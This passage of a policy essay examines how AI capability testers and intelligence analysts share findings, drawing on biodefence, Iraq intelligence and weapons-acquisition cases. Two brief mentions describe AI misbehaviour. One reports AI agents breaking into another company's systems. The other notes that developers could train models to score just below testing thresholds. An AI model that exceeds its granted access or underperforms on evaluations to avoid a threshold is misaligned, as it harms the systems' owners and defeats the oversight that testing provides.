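In the June round, Pulte also sent back 45 people on loan from other agencies. Fusion centres depend on borrowed staff, so a director can weaken one in a day without abolishing it. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, two senior Democrats warned that large cuts could endanger the organisation's mission, although they accepted that it could become smaller. But if Kerr and colleagues are right that centres take expertise from other offices, sending specialists home returns some of it.

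### Linking two departments by law

The United States uses a formal link between the two functions to decide which drugs and vaccines to stockpile against terrorist attacks. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for treatments that had almost no commercial market, and divided the stockpiling decision between two departments.

1. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides whether a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent is a "material threat" to the population, serious enough to affect national security.
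2. DHS estimates how many people a plausible, high-consequence attack would expose to the agent.
3. The Department of Health and Human Services works out how many of those people would fall ill, and which treatments would help.
4. The health department buys the treatments.

This arrangement makes the health department less likely to count the same intelligence twice, because it receives one official determination from one named source. But the determination is only a yes or a no. Two agents can both be material threats even if one is twenty times as dangerous as the other, so a buyer can't tell from the determination alone which to deal with first. The exposure estimate adds some detail about what an attack could do, but not about how likely one is. If health officials add their own safety margin to a figure that already assumes a severe attack, the two margins will compound, as in the antidote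 example.

The link also caused delay. In the first two years, DHS made only four determinations, covering anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2006 was meant to speed up the process, partly by letting the department assess similar agents together. That year, DHS added determinations for a larger group of agents, including plague and Ebola.

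A faster handoff would have saved months at most. The health department did not buy Ebola vaccines and drugs through BioShield until 2017, eleven years after the determination, because researchers first had to develop them.

Officials could shorten such delays by starting work before the determination is final. Suppose an early start costs $10 million and brings protection forward by a year, and there is a 70% chance that the agent is a material threat. The money is wasted if it isn't, so the expected waste is 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. The early start is worthwhile if a year of earlier protection against a real threat is worth more than $3 million ÷ 0.7, or about $4.3 million.

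GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the arrangement in 2011. It found that the two departments worked together but needed written procedures for doing so. Without such procedures, a good working relationship can end when the officials who built it change jobs.

Reviewers had more serious doubts about the method. In 2008, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the computer model that DHS used to compare biological threats. The reviewers objected that the model treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities, even though terrorists watch what defenders do and adapt. They advised against basing decisions on the model until DHS had corrected the faults.

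A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose terrorists might use either of two agents. For each, the chance of an attack is 5%, and an attack would kill 10,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 1,000. The government stockpiles a drug that cuts deaths from the first agent to 1,000. With fixed probabilities, the new total is

(0.05 × 1,000) + (0.05 × 10,000) = 550

which looks like a 45% improvement. But if everyone who would have used the first agent switches to the second, the total is 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths, and the drug has saved nobody. The truth probably lies in between, because some attackers will not know about the stockpile and others will lack the skill to switch.

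A one-way link is not enough, because after the health department decides what to buy, the threat analysts have to reconsider what attackers will do. The same is true when an AI company adds safeguards against one kind of misuse.

### Science, policy and the 1983 report

People who want to keep testers and threat analysts apart sometimes appeal to *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which the National Research Council published in 1983. Critics had accused regulators of adjusting their estimates of risk to suit policies they had already chosen, and some in industry wanted a separate central body to do the science. The report distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates how dangerous something is, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. It divided the assessment into four parts:

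- *Hazard identification* asks whether a chemical can cause a disease such as cancer.
- *Dose-response assessment* asks how the chance of disease changes with the dose.
- *Exposure assessment* asks who comes into contact with the chemical, and how much of it they receive.
- *Risk characterisation* combines the other three into an estimate of harm and describes their uncertainties.

The report rejected a separate assessment body on the grounds that assessors and decision-makers would find it harder to understand each other if they worked in different organisations. It still advised regulators to keep the ideas of assessment and decision-making distinct. Because assessors have to make many choices that science cannot settle, it also advised agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance.

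The 1983 report separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Testing a chemical on mice is like testing a model's abilities, and finding out who drinks the contaminated water is a little like finding out who would misuse the model. The report counted both the animal tests and the exposure findings as assessment, and gave risk characterisation the task of combining them. It therefore supports separating the findings of AI testers and intelligence analysts from a minister's decision about how much risk to accept, but it doesn't support separating the two groups from each other.

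Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, make a similar distinction for AI. They want governments to give one or more institutions the lead in evaluating the most sensitive threats, including what hostile states might do with models unlike any that Western companies are building. These institutions would work inside and outside the companies. But Zelikow and colleagues write that the evaluators "are not the right people to strike the balance" when a model is both useful and dangerous, and would leave that decision to democratic government.

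The National Research Council revised its advice in 2009, in *Science and Decisions*. By then some of the Environmental Protection Agency's assessments had been under way for more than a decade, including one of the solvent trichloroethylene. *Science and Decisions* kept the distinction between assessing and managing a risk, but recommended involving decision-makers from the beginning. They would first set out the options for reducing the danger, and assessors would then design a study to help choose between them.

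This can save time. In the padlock example, if the owner had told the police about the better lock, they could stop once they knew whether the chance of an attempt was above or below 4%. Otherwise they might spend months trying to decide between 10% and 12%. Before choosing a test, an AI tester could likewise ask what decision the result will affect. But a minister who helps to frame the question may also steer the answer, so the assessors need to control the method and the conclusions.

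### Rival analysts

The best argument for keeping the two functions apart is that separate bodies may make different mistakes. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons and took contrary evidence as a sign of deception. A rival team that started from another hypothesis would have had a reason to object.

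The Commission therefore wanted more *competing analysis*, in which separate teams study the same question. It was wary of more large centres because they could crowd out other views. It preferred small groups of coordinators who would find gaps and encourage disagreement without doing all the analysis themselves. For weapons proliferation, it proposed a centre of fewer than 100 people. The government set one up in 2005, and the centre later took on biological security as well. In 2025, ODNI decided to fold it and two other centres into other offices.

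The value of a second team depends on how officials use it and how independent it is of the first. Suppose 1,000 possible dangers come up and 50 are real. Each team recognises 80% of the real ones and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest.

| Arrangement | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 40 | 95 |
| Two independent teams, and officials act if either warns | 48 | 181 |
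| Two independent teams, and officials act only if both warn | 32 | 10 |
| Two teams that share an assumption, and officials act if either warns | 44 | 181 |

In the last row, a shared assumption makes both teams miss one real danger in ten, and the rest of their mistakes are independent. This halves the benefit of the second team, which finds four more real dangers instead of eight. Even with competing analysis, officials must still decide what to do when the teams disagree. A government that fears a missed attack will act on a warning from either team and respond to nearly twice as many false alarms.

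Experts are scarce, so each half of a divided team may be weaker than the whole. If the whole team misses 20% of real dangers and each half would miss 35%, then, provided their errors are independent, both halves would miss the same danger about 12% of the time, so dividing the team would still reduce the number of missed dangers. The advantage disappears when each half misses about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 20%.

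Competition can also make estimates worse. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its view of Soviet strategy. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel was independent of the CIA, but its members shared an outlook, so the exercise replaced one set of common assumptions with another.

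Keeping the bodies apart doesn't stop caveats from being lost when findings pass from one to the other. It also lets the same evidence reach a reader by more routes, and the reader may then count it twice. Two AI testing bodies that use the same test questions don't really produce rival assessments, even if they belong to different governments.

### Other proposals for AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes merging the two functions within the testing body. It would enlarge the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, into a body that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings into the President's daily briefing.

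This would shorten the path from a test result to a decision. But the staffing plan gives 40% to 60% of posts to technical research, 25% to 35% to security work such as trying to misuse models, and 10% to 15% to policy and strategy. It has no category for people who study foreign governments or terrorist groups. Unless other agencies supplied that knowledge, the body would base its threat warnings mainly on what models can do. The daily briefing is also a poor place for uncertain findings. The WMD Commission found that the brevity of the briefing's articles "leaves little room for doubts or nuance".

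In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council instead of a new agency. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to review accidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. After each meeting, the council would send a classified assessment to one White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency meeting or alert the President.

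Her agency had already brought competing companies together to share information about cyber threats. She calls that effort imperfect and thinks it lacked a regular schedule and someone who had to act on the results. The council would supply both without a new law.

A weekly meeting would cut the delay sharply. A finding that arrived at a random time would wait three and a half days on average for the next meeting, whereas the NCSC took six or seven months to replace its assessment after the tests of spring 2026. But the council could discuss only what its members had noticed. OpenAI, for example, took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

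Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week also invites false alarms. If each meeting has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

or 93%, and the average is 2.6 a year. An official who has sat through several may start to discount the next. Easterly's plan partly guards against this, because each assessment would include the evidence against a scenario as well as the evidence for it. It would help further if the council also had to say how likely the scenario was.

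Another objection is that company leaders would be judging accidents at their own firms and at competitors', and a government that relies on their expertise may find it hard to overrule them. Easterly's answer is to leave the decision to a public official, but that official would still depend on the companies for most of the facts unless government testers could check them.

### Combining the designs

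A government can use different designs for different tasks. Testers and threat analysts can work together on a test and still publish separate conclusions. AISI and the NCSC did this with the Zero Energy range, and the main caveat reached the public intact. One success is weak evidence, but the arrangement let the two bodies talk as they could in a merger, without requiring either to adopt the other's judgement. The National Security Agency's testing role and the Dutch network of institutes are closer to a merger.

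Full merger makes most sense when analysts have only hours to respond and most of the evidence is secret, as when an AI agent is spreading through a power company's network. Linking the two functions is usually enough for slower questions, such as which abilities to test for next year, and it leaves specialists in the offices that need them. If a joint team does borrow specialists, fixed terms of a year or two would partly answer Kerr and colleagues' objection, because the lending offices would know when their people were coming back.

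A government that merges or closely links its main bodies needs to pay separately for a rival view, since neither arrangement provides one. The rival team should use different tests and sources, because a second team that reads the same reports will often make the same mistake. It could be small. The Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen people when it questioned the CIA's figures for Soviet military spending in the 1970s, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to the armed forces.

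## What should a capability finding carry when it passes to another body?

Findings have to pass between organisations under any design a government chooses, because even a merged centre sends summaries to people outside it. A good handoff contains seven things besides the finding itself.

| Part | Error it reduces | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions and known limits | Lost nuance | Experiments in which people retold forecasts |
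| A probability range in numbers | Lost nuance | Experiments with readers of intelligence reports |
| The sources | Double-counting | The Iraq case and Bayes' rule |
| Any safety margin already added | Double-counting | The arithmetic of stacked caution |
| Findings that would change the judgement | Lag | American weapons programmes |
| An expiry date | Lag | Growth rates from AI tests |
| A way to recall it | Lag | The Iraq case |

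Only the first two have support from controlled experiments. People who retold an economic forecast left out its reliability until they saw an on-screen reminder, and a form with a space for "known limits" is a similar reminder. The case for recall and for naming sources comes mainly from intelligence work on Iraq, in which analysts reused a known fabricator's report and mistook one informant for several.

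### Describing the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, testers should report, for example, the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, how much the score varied between runs, and how people did on the same questions.

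Testers should also explain what a threat assessor can conclude from a score. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. An assessor who didn't know this might take a score of 75% as proof that the model is dangerous.

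Under the standard, testers should also describe disagreements about the results, predict how models will perform in the near future, and state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. All of this has to be in one document, because readers may miss details published elsewhere.

McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a bad test can meet the standard if the report describes it fully. The 28 criteria also don't include a safety margin, an expiry date or a recall procedure. These matter more to an agency that will build on the result for a year than to someone reading about a new model on release day.

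### Words, numbers or both?

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well readers understand the probability terms in American intelligence reports. They gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from real reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Readers gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the report's authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of four formats:

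- the words alone
- the words with a link to a table of the official ranges
- the words with the official range in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer
- the words followed by the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)"

The researchers then measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, when the official range is 5% to 20%. The two ranges share 10 points (5% to 15%) and together cover 19 (1% to 20%), so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%.

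The average overlap was 32% for readers who saw only words and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets. The other two formats did not help much. Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with sentences from climate reports. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 40% of the time when the range was in brackets and 27% when there was a link to a table. Readers opened that table only about one time in eight.

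*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analyses the 2019 data and describes a further experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical assessment that used a NATO probability scale. Readers who saw numerical ranges, with or without words, interpreted the probabilities significantly more consistently with the scale than those who saw only words.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since a reader who copies the range in brackets gets a perfect score. But the brackets are there to tell readers what the writer meant. A bigger limitation is that these experiments measured understanding rather than decisions, and probably few of the participants were officials who read such reports for work.

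Brackets also leave out how sure the tester is, which an assessor needs to know. Suppose one tester puts a probability between 28% and 32%, and another puts it between 10% and 50%, both with a best estimate of 30%. Under the British yardstick, both would write "unlikely (25–35%)", because the range in brackets only defines the word. The re-analysis points out that if analysts gave only numbers, the range could express their own uncertainty. A handoff should therefore include the tester's best estimate and the tester's own range, whether or not it also uses a word.

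### Naming what would defeat a weapon

The Pentagon has a formal method for identifying in advance which findings would change a plan. A *critical intelligence parameter* is a level of foreign capability that could stop an American weapon from doing its job. According to the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), an adversary "breaches" the parameter by exceeding that level.

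1. The manager of a weapons programme names the capability that would defeat the weapon, with help from intelligence analysts.
2. An intelligence centre watches for it.
3. If an adversary passes the level, the centre notifies the programme.
4. The manager calls a meeting of the programme's Configuration Steering Board, which considers how to respond.

In an invented example, a new aircraft can fire its missiles from 60 kilometres away, and the best foreign radar can detect it from 40 kilometres. The parameter is 60 kilometres, because a radar with a longer range would reveal the aircraft before it could fire. If radar range improves by 5 kilometres a year and a redesign takes three years, the programme has to start the redesign when radar range reaches 45 kilometres. If it waited until radar range breached the parameter, the aircraft would be vulnerable for three years. The Department of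 Defense's official instruction, *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), therefore tells the armed services to plan and pay for improvements before a breach can occur.

Unlike in most handoffs, the receiver here decides first what is worth reporting, because the weapon's designers know best what would defeat it. The same method could work for AI. In May 2025 the NCSC could have told AISI that it would review its own judgement about automated attacks as soon as a model completed a whole simulated network attack without human help. That would have started a review in the spring of 2026, regardless of the NCSC's publishing schedule.

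### What the auditors found

The method was less impressive in practice at first. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) reported that Pentagon officials considered these parameters a key link between weapons buyers and intelligence agencies. But in June 2016 the revised guidance on setting and monitoring them was still under legal review, and the armed services were still writing their own. Leaders had approved a proposal to make senior buying boards consider the parameters, but nobody had put it into effect.

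Training also varied by service. The Air Force required special training for staff who supplied intelligence to weapons programmes, the Army made its course optional because it lacked money, and the Navy had no formal service-wide training. A senior group meant to oversee the technical data that weapons need, such as the radar signatures of foreign aircraft, had never met. GAO's findings concern procedures, so they don't show how often a breach led to a better weapon.

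Three years later, GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) described a handoff that was failing in both directions. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops defences against ballistic missiles, was getting threat assessments late because intelligence staff had too many requests, and the agency had not told them which of its own requests mattered most. It risked designing weapons against outdated threats. The agency also told intelligence analysts little about how it used their work. Partly for that reason, the analysts had not validated the computer models of enemy missiles that the agency used to test its weapons, so errors in those models could have gone unnoticed.

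The fixes were mostly simple, but they took between two and five years. The two sides began meeting every quarter to compare priorities, and in May 2022 they agreed to jointly develop models of enemy missiles. In September 2024 a senior official ordered the agency to give intelligence analysts the information they needed to monitor threats to its next interceptor. GAO now counts all three of its recommendations as implemented, and intelligence officials said the meetings had greatly improved communication.

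Cook, Luckey and colleagues (2021) studied Air Force programmes in the RAND report *Improving Intelligence Support to the Future Warfighter*. They thought the main difficulty was building weapons for the threat that exists on delivery rather than the one that existed when officials wrote the requirements. They also identified disincentives to asking for threat analysis at all. One likely disincentive is that a manager who names the capability that would defeat a weapon, and then learns that an adversary has it, may face delays, higher costs or cancellation.

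Rules for handoffs can become outdated. The 2020 instruction refers to a joint system for setting military requirements. A new process replaced that system on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for weapons buyers. A trigger needs a named official who must act on it, and somebody has to update the name after every reorganisation.

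### Learning how far to trust a sender

A receiving body also needs to know how often the sender has been right. It can learn this if the sender makes forecasts with numbers and dates, and somebody later compares them with what happened.

The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes a forecasting tournament that the British government has run on an internal website since April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast, for example, whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date. In the first year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. The forecasters are anonymous, so a junior data scientist can challenge an ambassador, and officials can use the site from home because it is unclassified.

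The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs Cosmic Bazaar. In February 2023 it agreed with INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, to ask both groups of forecasters the same questions about science and technology and compare their answers. Earlier American platforms had failed for bureaucratic reasons, according to Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Challenge of Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) is a case study of the difficulty of getting American intelligence agencies to adopt this kind of forecasting.

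In another invented example, a laboratory has forecast 40 events at 80% each, and only 24 of them (60%) have happened. If the events were independent and each had an 80% chance, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of 24 or fewer happening, so the laboratory is almost certainly overconfident. The next time it reports 80%, the receiver should start from an estimate closer to 60%.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. The laboratory's score is

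0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.28

which is worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. If it had said 60%, it would have scored 0.24.

Forecasting scores have limits as a guide to trust. Cosmic Bazaar rates anonymous individuals, so a receiving body couldn't use it to look up a testing institute unless the institute entered under its own name. Skill at forecasting sea ice may not carry over to forecasting AI. Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to judge. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. If the true chance of each is 3%, there is still a 5% chance that none will happen. Testers can build a useful record sooner by forecasting things that will be known within months, such as whether any model will pass a certain test by June.

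### A complete record

The following record is invented, including the model, the institute and the results. In this example, the institute sends the record to a threat assessor on 1 March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Larch 4 correctly answered 78 of 120 written questions (65%) about why virology experiments had failed |
| Test conditions | Version of 3 February, safeguards off, one attempt at each question |
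| Human scores | Specialists 52%, science graduates 31% |
| Known limits | Nobody did any laboratory work, and a quarter of the questions cover techniques an attacker wouldn't need |
| Judgement | 60% chance (range 45% to 75%) that Larch 4 could give a science graduate specialist-level advice |
| Past accuracy | Of 50 earlier judgements at about 60%, 31 proved correct |
| Disagreement | One of five reviewers put the chance at 35% |
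| Sources | One test by the institute, numbered T-14; the developer's own report will reuse 80 of the questions |
| Safety margin | None in the 60%; graders counted five doubtful answers as correct, and without them the score is 61% |
| What would change the judgement | Down to 30% if a laboratory trial finds that the model doesn't help graduates; up to 85% if it doubles their success rate |
| Expiry | 1 September, or the release of a new version if that comes first |
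| Recall | Record B-27; the institute keeps a list of recipients and will notify all of them |

The assessor is studying a small group whose members have science degrees, and estimates a 10% chance that it will try to make a virus within a year. Without specialist advice, an attempt would have a 2% chance of success. The human scores show that graduates could gain a lot from such advice. But nobody in the test did laboratory work, so the assessor raises the chance of success only to 6%, not to the 15% that a real specialist might have.

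The test conditions matter most. The institute switched the safeguards off, but the group would have to get around them. The assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that it could, so the chance that the group gets specialist-level advice is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. The chance of a successful attack within the year is then

0.1 × (0.15 × 6% + 0.85 × 2%) = 0.26%

An assessor given only the sentence "Larch 4 gives specialist-level advice on virology" might have multiplied 10% by 6% and reached 0.6%, more than twice as high.

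The past accuracy gives no reason to adjust the 60%, because 31 out of 50 is 62%. The disagreement also matters little, because any figure from the dissenting reviewer's 35% to the top of the institute's range gives a result between 0.24% and 0.28%. But if the chance that the group will try could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the result could range from 0.13% to 0.52%. The assessor should therefore ask for more intelligence about the group before asking for another test.

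In April the developer publishes a similar score. If its test were entirely new and three times as likely to give that score when a model has the skill as when it doesn't, the assessor would raise the 60% to 82%. But the sources field shows that two-thirds of the questions are the same, so the assessor settles on a figure between 60% and 82%. The safety margin field shows that the generous marking affected the score but not the judgement, so the assessor doesn't lower the 60% to correct for it.

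The assessor can also check whether the institute is watching for the events that would most change the chance of an attack. A disappointing laboratory trial would lower the 60% to 30%, but it would lower the chance of an attack only from 0.26% to 0.23%. If somebody published a copy of the model without safeguards, that chance would rise to 0.44%. The institute had not listed this event because it would not change what the model can do. The assessor therefore asks the institute to send a warning if the safeguards fail, much as a weapons programme tells an intelligence centre what to watch for.

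On 1 September the assessor must either get a new record or mark the judgement as out of date. The right interval depends on how fast the subject changes. Under AISI's two doubling times for hacking, a judgement that would change once the time horizon tripled should last between 7 and 13 months. GAO noted that some American threat assessments for weapons programmes need an update only every two years, which may be often enough for tanks but is too long for AI. Capabilities can also jump before the expiry date, so the record also expires when a new version comes out.

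Finally, suppose that in June the institute discovers that the answers to T-14 had leaked into the model's training data. It withdraws record B-27 and tells everyone on the list. The assessor searches for "B-27" and finds every judgement that depends on it. This works only if anyone who passes the finding on includes the number and adds the new recipient to the list.

### What it costs

These additions make documents longer. If an institute sends out 200 findings a year and each record takes three hours, the records take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. McCaslin and colleagues found that testers could meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, and their report template is three pages long. The reader's time is a bigger problem, because people tend not to open a separate table even when it is one click away. The estimate, the main limitation and the expiry date therefore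 belong at the top, where a minister will see them, with the rest below for the assessor.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report and show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. The reader has to trust that body, but somebody outside the company has checked. An intelligence agency that can't identify an informant could give each one a permanent code, so that readers can tell when two reports share a source. However, anyone who collected all the reports with the same code could work out what the informant knows and perhaps who the informant is.

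Triggers are sensitive too. A list of the capabilities that would defeat American weapons would show an adversary what to build, and the Department of Defense keeps its examples on a classified network. A testing institute might also have to hide its thresholds from the developers whose models it tests, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below them.

A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. In the aircraft example, an adversary might give up on radar and detect the aircraft by its heat, without ever breaching the 60-kilometre parameter. An AI benchmark is easy to monitor but may leave out the step where attackers usually fail. Officials can reduce this risk by describing the outcome they fear, such as "detects the aircraft before it can fire", and treating the measurement as only one sign of it.

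Even a well-chosen trigger can be met by chance. Suppose the institute will review its judgement if a model scores at least 70% on a fresh set of 120 questions. A model whose true ability is 65% will reach that score about 15% of the time. If the institute tests eight new versions that are no better, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. Requiring a second test with new questions before a full review would cut the false alarm rate for each version to about 2%. However, it would delay the review and miss a few real improvements, since a model whose true ability had risen to 75% would pass both tests only 84% of the time.
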